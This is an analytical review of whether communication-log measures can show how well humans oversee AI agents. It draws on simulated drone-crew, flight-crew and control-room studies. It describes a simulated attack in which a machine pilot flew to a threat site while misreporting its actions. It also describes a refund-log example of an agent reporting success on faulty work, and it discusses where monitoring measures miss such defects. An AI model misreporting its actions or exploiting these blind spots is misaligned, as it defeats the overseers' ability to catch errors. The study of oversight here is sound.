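Ten minutes form 45 pairs, and 12 of those pairs match, so the recurrence rate is 27%. *Understanding health management and safety decisions using signal processing and machine learning* describes this rate as indicating how often a system revisits a past state.

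We then look for diagonal lines, in which each dot is one row below and one column to the right of the previous one. The dots for minutes 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 3 and 10 form a diagonal of length three because the same three-minute sequence happened twice. Both parties wrote in the first minute, only the overseer wrote in the second, and neither wrote in the third. The long silence while the agent was working produced another diagonal of length three and one of length two. The other four dots are isolated.

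**Compute determinism.** Determinism is the share of dots that belong to diagonal lines:

DET = (sum of l × P(l) for all lines of at least the minimum length) ÷ (sum of l × P(l) for all lines)

Here l is the length of a line and P(l) is the number of lines of that length, with a lone dot counting as a line of length one. With a minimum length of two, the lines contain 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of the 12 dots, so determinism is 67%. Raising the minimum to three excludes the line of length two and lowers determinism to 50%.

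A high value means that the pair's activity mostly repeats earlier sequences. Those sequences may not be useful, and the drone-crew experiments linked both very rigid and very loose patterns to worse performance. The method does not depend on the subject matter, and *A Methodological Framework to Study Change in Team Cognition* uses the same kind of score to track the regularity of team members' heart rates.

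The repeated sequence in the refund log covers quite different conversations. In the first three minutes, the overseer explains the task and the agent asks about the database. In the last three, the overseer asks about the running time, requests euros and mentions the finance team. If the overseer had used message 10 to ask why refunds were missing, no entry in the series would change, and determinism would still be 67%.

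### How window length and silence change the result

The log does not require one-minute windows, and determinism depends on the window length. With two-minute windows, the same ten minutes become the sequence B, S, S, B, O. Two pairs match, but neither is part of a longer matching sequence, so determinism falls to zero. Half-minute windows give 20 states and 95 matching pairs, of which 75 belong to diagonals, so determinism is 79%.

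The treatment of silence matters just as much. In the one-minute series, 10 of the 12 dots mark minutes in which neither party wrote. Repeated silence is arguably not a repeated pattern of communication. If those dots are removed, the remaining two form one short diagonal, so determinism becomes 100%.

| Window | Determinism with shared silence | Determinism without shared silence |
|---|---|---|
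| 30 seconds | 79% (75 of 95 dots) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| 1 minute | 67% (8 of 12) | 100% (2 of 2) |
| 2 minutes | 0% (0 of 2) | 0% (0 of 1) |

The same ten minutes can therefore appear completely patterned or completely unpatterned. A longer record would make the results less erratic, but the choices would still affect them. If the conversation had ended at ten minutes and the software had kept recording for ten more while the overseer was at lunch, the added silence would have raised determinism in the one-minute series from 67% to 96%, although the conversation was the same.

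Demir and colleagues calculated determinism with windows that grew one second at a time, and chose one minute because average determinism no longer increased beyond that point. This is more defensible than guessing, but it fits the window to crews who exchanged messages throughout a 40-minute mission. An agent that works alone for an hour and then sends five messages in a minute would probably need a different window. Researchers should also choose the window before they compare scores with errors caught, so that they can't try many windows and report the one that happened to fit.

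It also isn't clear that silence should be left out. *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* lists silence time among the measures researchers have used to estimate coordination, and an overseer may be checking the agent's work while silent. If the series also recorded when the overseer opened a file or ran a test, it would capture some of that checking. Without such records, reporting determinism both with and without shared silence would at least show how much the result depends on silence.

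Another version avoids windows by comparing who sent each message, ignoring when. Gorman and colleagues use it to study turn-taking in medical teams. For the 15 messages in the refund log, 37 of 55 dots are on diagonals, so determinism happens to be 67% again. But with only two parties, many short sequences repeat by chance, so the figure needs a baseline, such as the average for the same messages in random order. In a chat program that forces the parties to alternate, determinism is at or very near 100% no matter how the overseer behaves.

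Working conditions also affect the score. In the game studied in *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry*, a drone operator and players on the ground had to round up moving targets. Fog made the teams' talk more repetitive, significantly raising both the recurrence rate and determinism. An overseer's score might likewise change when the agent's display becomes harder to follow, even if the overseer checks just as carefully.

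### Detecting disturbances in real time

A program can recalculate determinism in a window that moves forward as new messages arrive, instead of giving one score for a whole session. Gorman and colleagues did this with the record of a simulated surgery in which a fire broke out in the operating room. Determinism dropped at about the time of the fire, as the team's usual turn-taking broke down. Some delay is unavoidable with this method because, one minute after a disturbance begins, nine-tenths of a ten-minute window still comes from before it.

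Another approach is to have a program forecast the next values from the recent record and raise an alarm when the forecast error falls outside the range that contains 99% of ordinary errors. By design, about 1% of ordinary checks produce a false alarm. A program that checked once a minute would raise nearly five false alarms in an eight-hour day, and an overseer who already receives too many approval requests might soon ignore the alarms.

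The larger limitation is that these methods detect a change in the pattern of activity without identifying its cause. An alarm might mean that the agent has failed, that the overseer has just found an error, or that somebody has joined the conversation. The methods can also miss disturbances. In the multiplayer game, a deliberate disruption of the task had no significant overall effect on recurrence or determinism. A silent defect is even harder to detect, because the agent reports success and the overseer has no reason to respond differently. In the refund log, the exchange after 6:30 would look the same if the program had been correct.

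## Experiments with simulated drone crews

Nancy Cooke and colleagues in Arizona have run some of the most direct tests of these measures on teams with a machine member. Their crews fly a simulated drone, and *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* summarizes three of the experiments, with 20, 30 and 20 crews. Most of the results concern teamwork, because the crew members worked alongside the machine pilot instead of supervising it. But the researchers also deliberately made the machine pilot fail, and in one simulated attack it flew to a dangerous site and told the crew otherwise.

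### The task and the people who did it

As in the studies behind the coordination score, a navigator plans the route, a pilot flies the aircraft, and a photographer takes pictures of the targets. They communicate by text, and each sees information that the others need. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and has 11 to 13 targets, or 20 in the hardest version.

The researchers used three main outcomes:

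- **Team performance** starts at 1,000 points. Crews lose points for alarms, missed targets and a low rate of good photographs, which counts most.
- **Target efficiency** also starts at 1,000. Crews lose a point for each second they spend near a target and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph.
- **Situation awareness** records whether the crew overcame each planned roadblock.

Of the three measures, situation awareness comes closest to measuring errors caught, because it depends on noticing that something is wrong and acting on it. The other two depend mainly on speed and good photographs.

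The participants were university students, not military crews. Most were in their early twenties, and they earned $10 an hour. In the first experiment they trained for an hour and a half before their first mission, and their mistakes put nobody in danger. Professional crews would know the work and each other far better, and might respond quite differently to a failing pilot.

### Three kinds of pilot

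In the first experiment, every pilot was a student, but the researchers told the navigators and photographers in half of the crews that their pilot was a synthetic agent. The pilots did not know about the deception, which may not have been very convincing. When Cooke and colleagues asked afterwards, 90% of those who had been told this said they had suspected that the pilot was human, although the question may have prompted some of them to say so.

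Accounts of the other crews differ too. *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, by Demir, McNeese and Cooke, reports that the researchers told these crews their pilot was a human in another location. The 2019 summary adds that all three members saw each other when they signed their consent forms. If so, these crews differed from the rest in having met their pilot as well as in what they believed about the pilot.

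The second experiment used a real agent built with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought processes such as memory retrieval. Ten crews had this agent as their pilot, ten had a student, and ten had an experimenter who knew the task well and asked teammates for information at the right times.

The agent flew well with simple simulated teammates, scoring 889 compared with an average of 767 for human pilots, but in real crews it scored lower than the student pilots. It could not understand ambiguous messages, so the researchers gave its human teammates a template for writing to it. In four missions it stopped interacting, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. Current language models understand free text far better, so this agent's weaknesses are a poor guide to theirs.

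In the third experiment, an experimenter imitated the ACT-R agent in all 20 crews so the researchers could control its failures. These crews flew ten missions over two sessions, whereas the earlier crews flew five.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Student, whom half the crews believed to be synthetic | ACT-R agent, student or expert | Experimenter imitating the agent |
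| Team performance | No significant difference | Expert's crews best, the others about equal | Rose over the missions |
| Target efficiency | Lower with the supposed agent | Expert's crews best, agent's crews worst | Rose over the missions |
| Situation awareness | No usable data | Expert's crews best, the others about equal | Depended on the type of failure |
| Pushing and pulling | Less planning and more suggestions with the supposed agent | Agent's crews mostly pulled, the others mostly pushed | Pushing rose and pulling fell |
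| Determinism | Higher with the supposed agent, according to the summary | Highest with the agent, lowest with the students | More flexible crews reportedly coped better with failures |

The first experiment produced no usable data on situation awareness because its roadblocks were breaks in communication that most crews did not notice. In a text chat, it is hard to tell whether a message failed to arrive or a teammate had nothing to report.

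The expert pilot had the clearest effect. Cooke and colleagues found that the type of pilot accounted for about 45% of the variation in team performance in the second experiment. The expert's crews averaged 398 points, the agent's 293 and the students' 249. The difference between the agent's and the students' crews was not significant (p = 0.178). Only the expert's crews improved over the missions.

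### Does pushing predict performance?

In the second experiment, crews that volunteered more information tended to perform better and overcome more roadblocks. This is the main evidence from these experiments for treating volunteered information as a sign of good teamwork.

The expert pilots could explain much of the correlation between pushing and performance across all 30 crews. Their crews pushed more than they pulled and also performed best, so the correlation could appear even if pushing made no difference among crews with the same type of pilot. The students' crews also pushed more than they pulled, yet they performed no better than the agent's crews, which pulled more than they pushed.

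The expert also contributed mainly by asking questions. The script had the pilot request information about each target at the right time, which prompted teammates to share it. Those requests lower the anticipation ratio, as do leaders' questions in Sperry's better navy teams.

Some pushes are also a sign of trouble. In the first experiment, crews that made more suggestions to teammates, which the researchers classed as pushes, processed their targets less well (p < 0.0001). The suggestions may have distracted people, or crews may have made more of them because the work was going badly. Crews that believed their pilot was synthetic made 696 suggestions, and the other crews made 511. Cooke and colleagues took this as a sign that people want more control over a machine, although the overall difference was not statistically significant.

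The researchers sorted the 22 crews that flew the ten-mission version into three groups by performance, target efficiency and the number of failures they overcame. They then counted the pushes and pulls per minute in the crews' messages during normal flight, during failures of a crew member's display, and during failures of the pilot, such as repeatedly asking the same question. Dividing a group's average push rate by its average pull rate gives its approximate anticipation ratio.

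| Crews | Normal flight | Display failures | Pilot failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best eight | 1.18 ÷ 0.81 = 1.46 | 1.59 ÷ 1.22 = 1.30 | 2.04 ÷ 1.63 = 1.25 |
| Middle seven | 1.12 ÷ 0.68 = 1.65 | 1.43 ÷ 1.04 = 1.38 | 1.57 ÷ 1.26 = 1.25 |
| Weakest seven | 0.94 ÷ 0.85 = 1.11 | 1.42 ÷ 1.35 = 1.05 | 1.50 ÷ 1.39 = 1.08 |

The ratio of volunteered information to questions separates the weakest crews from the rest, but not the best from the middle group, which had the higher ratio in normal flight. The best crews differed in how much more information they volunteered and how many more questions they asked when the pilot failed. Their ratio fell during failures because their questions increased faster than their volunteered information. The theory behind the ratio predicts the opposite, that good teams under pressure ask less and anticipate more.

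The total number of messages did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.80), so sorting messages into pushes and pulls provided information that a simple count would have missed.

But the comparison is partly circular. The number of failures overcome was one of the three figures that defined the best crews, and a crew could overcome these failures only by sending messages. If the pilot kept asking the same question, for example, a teammate had to send the information about the next target. A high rate of pushing during a failure may therefore just show that the crew was fixing it. The same rate could be much less informative in other work, where an overseer might fix an error by editing a file.

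### Training crews to volunteer information

A stronger test is to change how crews communicate and see whether they then correct more failures. A later experiment did this with 30 crews, each with two participants and an experimenter playing the AI pilot. Bhatti (2021), in *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust*, describes its three kinds of training:

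- **Coordination training** taught participants which information each teammate had. In a practice mission, the pilot volunteered information early and asked again when a teammate was late in supplying it.
- **Calibration training** warned participants that the pilot was still under development and would sometimes malfunction. The trainers told them to be persistent, for example by sending a message again.
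- **Control training** covered only the roles and the task.

Crews with coordination training had higher anticipation ratios, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose which crews received the training. However, the training also taught these participants, and no others, who had which information. That knowledge could have helped them notice a failure however much information they sent without being asked. An employer who raised the ratio another way, such as by telling an agent to report more often, would have no reason to expect the same benefit.

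The calibration training warned participants that the pilot would malfunction. Their trust in the pilot held up better over time, but their crews performed no better than the control group. At least in this case, the warning was not enough to make people better at dealing with malfunctions.

### Pushing as a sign of trust

Bhatti used data from the training experiment to test whether pushing could also measure trust. Team members might come to trust a teammate who often anticipates what they need. A log could then show how trust changes during a mission, whereas a questionnaire measures trust only when someone fills it in.

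Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first mission, which had no failures, and again after the fifth. Bhatti compared these ratings with the number of unrequested messages in 28 crews. The three correlations between trust and messages among the human teammates ranged from −0.02 to 0.17, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and none was significant.

A second analysis found that during missions with failures, photographers tended to trust navigators more when the navigators pushed more information to them, up to a point. The model accounted for only 10.9% of the variation in trust. It also appears to treat 112 ratings from only 28 crews as independent observations, which can make a weak pattern look more certain than it is.

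Neither analysis could test whether people trust an agent more when it volunteers information, because the script did not let the pilot volunteer anything. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues report in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate in a Dynamic Task* that navigators pushed significantly more information to the pilot in missions with failures. Photographers also pushed more, but the increase was just short of significance (p = 0.060). The paper's abstract gives the opposite result for messages to the pilot, but the detailed results show an increase.

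Trust in the pilot fell in the same missions. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that participants were exerting more control over a pilot that behaved abnormally. An overseer may likewise send an agent many unrequested instructions because it has stopped working properly, so these messages are not reliable evidence of smooth cooperation.

### Is moderate determinism best?

Demir, McNeese and Cooke argue that a crew's pattern of communication should be neither too rigid nor too loose. They measure rigidity with a score called determinism, which is higher when the pattern repeats more. In the second experiment, the agent's crews had the most rigid patterns and the students' crews the loosest. The expert's crews were in between and performed best. They call this middle state "metastable".

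The percentages they print come from individual crews chosen as examples.

| Experiment | Example crew | Determinism | The researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pilot known to be human | 46% | Less predictable |
| First | Supposedly synthetic pilot | 77.6% | More predictable |
| Second | Student pilot | 34% | Unstable |
| Second | Expert pilot | 47% | Metastable |
| Second | ACT-R agent | 52% | Rigid |
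| Third | High-performing crew | 48% | More rigid than the low-performing crew |
| Third | Low-performing crew | 54% | Less rigid than the high-performing crew |

The labels do not follow a consistent scale. The text treats a score of 46% as low predictability in the first experiment and 47% as a good balance in the second. In the third, it describes the better crew as more rigid, although that crew scored lower. It concludes from the third experiment that flexible crews coped better with failures, which fits the scores but contradicts the description.

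If the labels are ignored, the percentages fit the theory better. The three examples from better-performing crews or groups are 46%, 47% and 48%, and all the others fall above or below that range. But these are only seven of the 70 crews, and the researchers did not set a "moderate" range in advance. The expert's example crew and the agent's differ by only five percentage points. Changing the time window alone can change determinism by more than that, as it did in the refund log.

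The evidence for a difference between groups is also uneven. In their 2016 report on the first experiment, Cooke and colleagues found no significant difference in determinism between crews with a supposedly synthetic pilot and the others (p = 0.230, with 7.9% of the variation explained). The 2019 summary nevertheless lists more stable coordination in the supposedly synthetic crews as a key finding. The earlier analysis used the order of senders and receivers, while the later one used whether each member sent any message in a given minute. Both findings could therefore be right, but a result that depends on which measure is used would be a weak basis for judging anyone.

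Three groups make it hard to show that moderate determinism is best, especially when the groups differ in other ways. The expert pilot knew the task and asked for information at the right times, which could have produced both better photographs and moderate determinism. In the first experiment, more predictable crews tended to process targets less efficiently, whichever pilot they thought they had. This suggests that less determinism is better, at least within the range of those crews. The abstract of *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* describes a curved relationship between coordination and performance as an assumption of the study.

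A convincing test would compare many crews that all have the same type of pilot. It would have to show that crews with middling scores outperform crews with lower or higher scores, and that the same range of scores is best in a new set of crews.

High determinism might also reflect a broken agent. In the example with the ACT-R pilot, determinism tended to be high when all three crew members were silent, as they were between about 30 and 35 minutes into the mission. This agent sometimes stopped responding, so part of the link between rigid communication and poor performance may come from breakdowns that anyone could have noticed without recurrence analysis.

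Two other experiments suggest that determinism depends heavily on working conditions. In one, the multiplayer game, fog made teams' talk more repetitive. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* reports that the fog also slowed the ten all-human teams. The increase in determinism came from the drone operator, who had a map and had to keep telling the players on the ground where the targets were. The determinism of the ground players' talk did not change significantly.

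Once the researchers accounted for fog and the other conditions, determinism did not predict team performance, but the amount of talk among ground players did. Teams that talked more took longer. These recurrence scores left out silence, so silence cannot explain the result.

In the comparison of text and voice crews, Cooke and colleagues measured the stability of coordination with the Hurst exponent, which is higher when a score tends to keep drifting in the same direction. Coordination was significantly more stable in text crews (0.95 against 0.90), but performance did not differ significantly. The Hurst exponent is not the same as determinism, but here too the technology changed a coordination measure without a clear change in performance.

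### When people believe that their teammate is an AI

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) repeated the idea behind the first drone experiment with a different task in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team*. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Ten teams had three ordinary participants. In another 12, the third member was an expert experimenter whom the others believed to be an AI called Alice.

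The teams with the supposed AI passed significantly fewer rings, even though their third member knew the task better. Team type accounted for about 54% of the variation in this score. This suggests that adding a capable agent does not necessarily make a team perform well. However, the researchers tested the all-human teams first, so something else may have differed between the two groups.

Participants who thought they were working with an AI also spoke less often and for less time. Qin and colleagues suggest that this contributed to their poorer performance, but the all-human teams were still significantly better in trials where nobody could communicate. Allowing a few fixed commands or free speech made no significant difference to either type of team. Less talk was a sign that the teams differed, but probably not the main cause of the gap in performance.

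The participants' behavior at the controls, which a transcript would not record, differed much more. Those who believed their teammate was an AI made significantly more control movements, while the expert playing Alice made about as many as the human in the same role. These participants may have been trying to compensate for faults they expected the AI to have.

Their ratings of Alice's helpfulness and trustworthiness also rose over time, but they still performed worse than the all-human teams. A team's growing sense that the collaboration is going well is therefore weak evidence that the team is performing well.

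Chung and colleagues studied 30 teams in which two people commanded two agents that moved colored blocks. The agents were either fully reliable or worked only half the time. Teams that finished sooner tended to have more trust in the team, more agreement about whom to trust, and more similar communication patterns between the two people.

The unreliable agents may explain part of this, since an agent that fails half the time needs more commands and takes longer, and people trust it less. Even if the pattern held among teams with equally reliable agents, the outcome measured was speed. People had to give orders to agents that sometimes failed, but they did not have to check whether the agents' reports were true.

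### The pilot that misreported

Near the end of the tenth and last mission in the third drone experiment, the researchers simulated a malicious cyberattack on the pilot. The pilot flew the aircraft to a site that the crew knew to be a threat, while claiming to be doing something else. The crew had limited time to notice and respond.

The attack is the closest case in these experiments to an AI agent that misreports its own actions, and the crews handled it poorly. In the other failures, the crew had some sign of trouble. When a display went blank, the person using it could see the problem and ask for the missing information. When the pilot repeated a question or left a target too early, that behavior was a clue. During the attack, however, the pilot's messages were part of the problem, and a crew that relied on them would have had no reason to act.

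To detect the attack, the crew had to compare those messages with another source. The navigator had a map and could see the aircraft's speed and altitude, so some evidence was probably available. But a message log shows that someone checked this evidence and doubted the pilot only if they wrote to the others about it.

The researchers describe two crews from this mission in more detail. All three members of the high-performing crew wrote more during each failure, and they overcame every problem, including the attack. The low-performing crew dealt with the display failure but not the other two problems. Its navigator sent nothing during the pilot's ordinary failure. During the attack, its photographer either did not anticipate what the others needed or did not realize anything was wrong.

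These are the same two crews whose determinism was 48% and 54%. The successful crew's higher activity is consistent with good oversight, but detecting the attack may have caused the activity rather than the reverse, since people who realize their aircraft is heading for a threat have a lot to write about. A measure that predicts who will notice an attack would have to use messages from before it, and two crews are far too few to test such a measure.

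Changes over the ten missions give another reason for caution. Team performance, target efficiency, observers' ratings of teamwork and the amount of pushing all rose. Crews also overcame more display failures, but fewer of the pilot's ordinary failures. Some of the pilot's failures were harder than others, so crews may not have become worse at handling equally difficult ones. Even so, someone who looked only at the teamwork scores would have concluded that crews were improving and missed that they were correcting the pilot less often.

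The design also makes the poor result on the attack hard to generalize. Each crew faced the attack once, at the end of the mission with the most targets, after one mission without failures and eight in which the pilot had made mistakes but had not been under attack. High workload and fatigue may have contributed. With 20 crews and one attack each, any estimate of how often people catch this kind of deception would be rough. If five crews had caught it, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 49%. The summary also omits the false alarm rate, which is needed to tell a vigilant crew from one that doubted everything.

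The training experiment used a similar hijacking, in which the pilot again flew to an enemy location and gave deceptive replies. Crews with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures overall, but that total combines the hijacking with simpler malfunctions, such as not responding properly to messages. The training may have helped only with the malfunctions that crews could already see.

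## Studies of flight crews

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. One flies the aircraft, while the monitoring pilot (called the "pilot not flying" in older papers) watches the instruments and the flying pilot's actions and speaks up when something is wrong. Few other kinds of teamwork resemble overseeing an AI agent as closely. Simulators also let researchers give every crew the same weather and mechanical fault, and record everything the pilots say.

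Baker and colleagues cite *Analyzing Cockpit Communications* (Sexton and Helmreich, 2000) for the estimate that communication errors could explain 70% to 80% of aviation accidents over the previous two decades. Scoring ordinary talk is harder than studying a crash, where investigators know the outcome and can search the recording for the remark that went wrong. *A context for error* (Nevile, 2005) notes in its preface that investigators have rarely discussed how to judge the quality of a crew's interaction from a recording.

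### How much crews talk

*Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee and colleagues, NASA, 1986) tested whether tired crews fly worse. Twenty volunteer crews flew a realistic simulated flight in which an unexpected mechanical fault raised their workload. Half came to the simulator within two or three hours of finishing a busy three-day run of short flights, and the other half had been off duty for at least three days. The crews who had just finished work were more tired, but an expert observer rated their performance higher, and they talked significantly more.

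The NASA researchers took this as a sign that communication predicts performance, but the pilots' familiarity with each other could have increased both. Pilots at the end of a three-day trip have usually just flown it together, and *Communications indices of crew coordination* (Kanki, Foushee and Lozito, 1987) attributes the better performance of such crews to the time they have had to settle on a way of communicating. The observer may also have rated talkative crews higher partly because they talked more.

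Later studies did not find the same link. Zijlstra, Waller and Phillips (2012), in *Setting the tone*, filmed 18 two-person crews on a US university course. All the pilots were licensed, but none had flown as part of a crew before. Two coders watched the preparations before takeoff, which averaged 17 minutes, and marked which of ten kinds of remark each pilot made in every ten-second interval. These included commands, questions, answers, disagreement and laughter. The coders agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.82). A flight instructor rated each crew's whole flight, and the researchers classed seven crews as effective and 11 as less effective. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they made any of the ten kinds of remark.

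With so few crews, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, Zijlstra and colleagues report a similar result from a 2004 study of 14 nuclear control room crews, *Effects of adaptive behaviors and shared mental models on control crew performance*. High-performing and average crews did much the same things equally often during routine work and differed only in a crisis. So the 1986 finding that better crews talk more has not held up well, at least for routine work.

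Sexton and Helmreich used a computer to count particular kinds of words, rather than remarks, in the speech of three-person crews in a NASA Boeing 727 simulator. They found moderate to high correlations between the use of some kinds of words and each person's performance and error rate. Language in a crew's first flights was also associated with errors in later flights, which makes it less likely that the errors caused the language. They call these results preliminary.

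The crews said "we", "our" and "us" more often the longer they had been together, and captains said these words more often than the other two crew members. A high score based on these words could therefore reflect rank or familiarity.

### Who answers whom, and in what order

Kanki, Foushee and Lozito classified what two-person crews said in a simulator as either starting an exchange or responding to one. Crews that made few errors communicated in a standard way, which the researchers believe helped the pilots predict each other's behavior. According to Zijlstra and colleagues, a 1989 article by the same three researchers found that good crews communicated in similar ways, while weak crews each communicated differently.

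Determinism, the measure of repetition from the drone experiments, does not show whether a crew communicates like other good crews. A crew can score high by repeating the same odd exchange all day. Applying the 1980s finding to an overseer would require collecting logs from overseers known to be good and measuring how closely a new log resembles them.

It is unclear how well the finding has held up. Kanki, Greaud and Irwin (1989), in *Communication variations and aircrew performance*, studied 18 pilots, or nine crews at most, in another realistic simulation. They sorted responses into replies, acknowledgments and no response. They again described a standard form of communication, but wrote only that it "should" improve performance.

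*Analyzing communication sequences for team training needs assessment* (Bowers, Jentsch and colleagues, 1998) is the main source for the claim that the order of a crew's remarks reveals more than counts of them. *How Personality and Communication Patterns Affect Online ad-hoc Teams Under Pressure* lists the study's seven codes as questions and other expressions of uncertainty, calls for action, acknowledgments, fuller responses, plans, facts, and talk unrelated to the task. In two simulated flight tasks, the order of remarks showed strong differences between better and worse crews that simple counts would not have shown.

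*Exploring Sequential Data* (1998), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, objected that the analysis did not lead to a better understanding of what the crews were doing. The study was also exploratory. Seven codes allow 49 pairs of consecutive remarks and 343 sequences of three, so a researcher searching them all will probably find some that distinguish good crews from bad only by chance. Researchers would need to test these patterns on new crews to learn which are real.

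Zijlstra and colleagues used a program called Theme to search for patterns. It first finds pairs of remarks that occur in the same order, with about the same delay between them, more often than chance would explain. For example, one pilot might ask a question and the other might give a command about five seconds later, even with other remarks in between. The program then joins pairs into longer patterns and discards any that are incomplete versions of others. The researchers counted only patterns that occurred at least three times before takeoff.

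| Average per crew | 11 less effective crews | 7 effective crews | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of any pattern | 40.3 | 24.1 | 0.118 |
| Different patterns | 8.5 | 4.3 | 0.056 |
| Different patterns involving only one pilot | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.012 |

The researchers had expected effective crews to have more patterned talk, but on average they had less. *Fluid and stable* (Uitdewilligen, Rico and Waller, 2018) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that crews with more patterned talk did better. Effective crews were instead distinguished by fewer one-person patterns and by steadier pattern length and complexity (p = 0.019 and 0.018).

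Most one-person patterns came from the pilot not flying, who accounted for 58 of the 75 in the less effective crews. In 45 of those 58, this pilot asked a question or made an observation and then supplied the answer after the flying pilot apparently said nothing. The number of one-person patterns had a substantial negative correlation with effectiveness (−0.53), while the number of questions had almost none (−0.06), so counting questions would not have revealed this.

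These results are fragile. Zijlstra and colleagues tested five differences and set their threshold at 0.02, which allows about a 10% chance of at least one false positive. With the more usual 5%, the threshold would have been 0.01, and none of the five would have passed. They also report that the pattern measures together classified 16 of the 18 crews correctly (88.9%). But they fitted the formula to those same crews, and calling every crew "less effective" would have been right for 11 of them.

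Another weakness is the criterion, an instructor's rating of each crew. The rating partly measured communication, because the instructor's checklist included whether crew members clearly communicated and acknowledged the division of work. Only one instructor rated each crew, after sitting behind the pilots and acting as air traffic control. The paper doesn't state whether the coders knew the ratings, but they coded only the minutes before takeoff, so they couldn't have heard anything go wrong during the flight.

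### Routine work and emergencies

A communication pattern that helps in routine work may do harm in an emergency. Lei, Waller and colleagues (2016), in *Team Adaptiveness in Dynamic Contexts*, studied airline crews in a simulator as conditions changed. Uitdewilligen and colleagues report that, across the 12 crews, three features of their talk were associated with better performance in routine conditions and worse performance in non-routine ones: how long a pattern took to unfold, how many smaller patterns it contained, and how often the speaker changed within it.

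For comparison, *The benefits of flexible team interaction during crises* (Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller, 2009) coded the words and gestures of 14 nuclear control room crews during a simulated crisis. According to Psych Safety's summary, the 61 operators worked in an exact replica of their own control room, and the coding covered the first 15 minutes. The better crews had fewer interaction patterns, and those patterns were shorter, involved fewer people and had less back-and-forth.

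| Feature of the talk | Routine work | Emergency or unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|
| More back-and-forth | Better crews (Lei and colleagues; Zijlstra and colleagues) | Weaker crews (Lei and colleagues; Stachowski and colleagues) |
| Longer, more complex patterns | Better crews (Lei and colleagues); weaker crews, but not significantly (Zijlstra and colleagues) | Weaker crews (Lei and colleagues; Stachowski and colleagues) |

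The results on back-and-forth come closest here to a replication, since two studies agree in each column. But Waller was an author of all three papers, the definitions differ, and the samples are tiny. With 12 crews, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study of that size can detect only very strong relationships and will tend to overestimate the ones it detects. In the nuclear study, the difference in the number of patterns had a p-value of 0.08, although Zijlstra and colleagues later described it as significant.

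A larger experiment supports the idea that patterns lose their value when the work changes. Uitdewilligen and colleagues had 41 three-person teams fight simulated fires in nine scenarios over three days, and changed the task in the fourth and seventh scenarios. The researchers looked for repeated sequences in the teams' actions rather than their speech. These sequences became more strongly associated with good performance as teams gained experience, but after each change the association returned to its initial level.

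A score that rewards back-and-forth in routine work and penalizes it in an emergency can be used only by someone who knows which situation applies. Pilots and control room operators usually have alarms that signal an emergency, but a silent defect sets off no alarm for the developer or for anyone scoring the log.

When the nuclear researchers went back to their recordings, they also noticed that weaker crews let the written emergency procedure determine how they understood the event, and received information passively. Stronger crews used the procedure as a tool and also communicated in ways it did not prescribe. Overseers of AI agents may differ in a similar way, with some following an agent's report from top to bottom and others bringing their own questions. But the researchers presumably already knew which crews had done well, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits a known outcome.

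### Speaking up about errors

Pilots use "challenge and response" for many checklists. One pilot reads out an item, such as the flaps, and the other checks the setting and says what it is, so both attend to it. The monitoring pilot also has a duty to challenge outside checklists. For example, if air traffic control has cleared the aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet and it sinks to 4,900, the monitoring pilot should say so at once, and the flying pilot should acknowledge the warning and climb back.

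Rank can discourage crew members from speaking directly. Fischer and Orasanu (1999) report that in earlier studies of simulated flights, first officers spoke less directly to captains than captains did to them, although both became more direct when there was a problem. Fischer and Orasanu also suspected that speakers soften a correction of an obvious mistake more than a reminder about something a colleague overlooked, because the correction calls the colleague's skill into question.

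Captains and coders can both easily miss a softened warning. Cookson's *Making Sense of Culture in the Cockpit* analyzes the crash of a Japan Airlines flight in Anchorage, Alaska, where the Japanese first officer hinted at safety concerns without stating them to the American captain. Most of the coding schemes above would probably count such a hint as an observation, the same as a remark about good weather.

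None of these studies compared challenges with errors caught. The closest evidence comes from Zijlstra and colleagues, who had a code for "disagreeing". Their example is a pilot telling the other that a setting should be 4200, which is what a monitoring pilot is supposed to do. The coders marked disagreement in only about 23 ten-second intervals across all 18 crews, and one crew accounted for nine of them. Crews that disagreed more received slightly worse ratings, though the correlation (−0.28) was not significant.

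That doesn't mean disagreement is harmful, because a crew that makes more mistakes has more to disagree about. Suppose one crew makes ten errors, of which the monitoring pilot points out six and the flying pilot corrects five. Another crew makes three errors, and its members point out and correct all three. The first crew has twice as many challenges but leaves five errors uncorrected. A useful score would have to divide by the number of errors, and knowing that number would again require seeded errors.

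It also matters whether anyone acts on the challenge. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026), a review of 51 publications on ships' crews and similar teams, does not accept the frequency of communication as evidence that a team is thinking together. A message counts only if it concerns the task, someone else takes it up, and it contributes to a change in the team's understanding or plans. In the refund log, the overseer's question about whether the totals matched would not count, because the agent's true but uninformative answer changed nothing.

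### Standard phrases

Pilots learn fixed wording for clearances, checklists and warnings, and much of the value of coding cockpit talk depends on it. Fixed wording makes it easier for two coders to agree on how to classify a remark. It also helps them detect omissions. If the rules require a pilot to repeat an instruction back and the recording contains no repetition, a coder can mark an error. No rule required the developer in the refund example to state which dates they had checked, so a coder could not tell from the log that a statement was missing.

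Even in aviation, wording is less standard than the manuals suggest. UKFSC's *FOCUS 126* (2024), a flight safety magazine, describes radio traffic at New York's JFK airport as very fast and full of slang and informal abbreviations, which confuse even native English speakers. A coding scheme based on the official phrases would repeatedly count normal radio traffic there as lapses.

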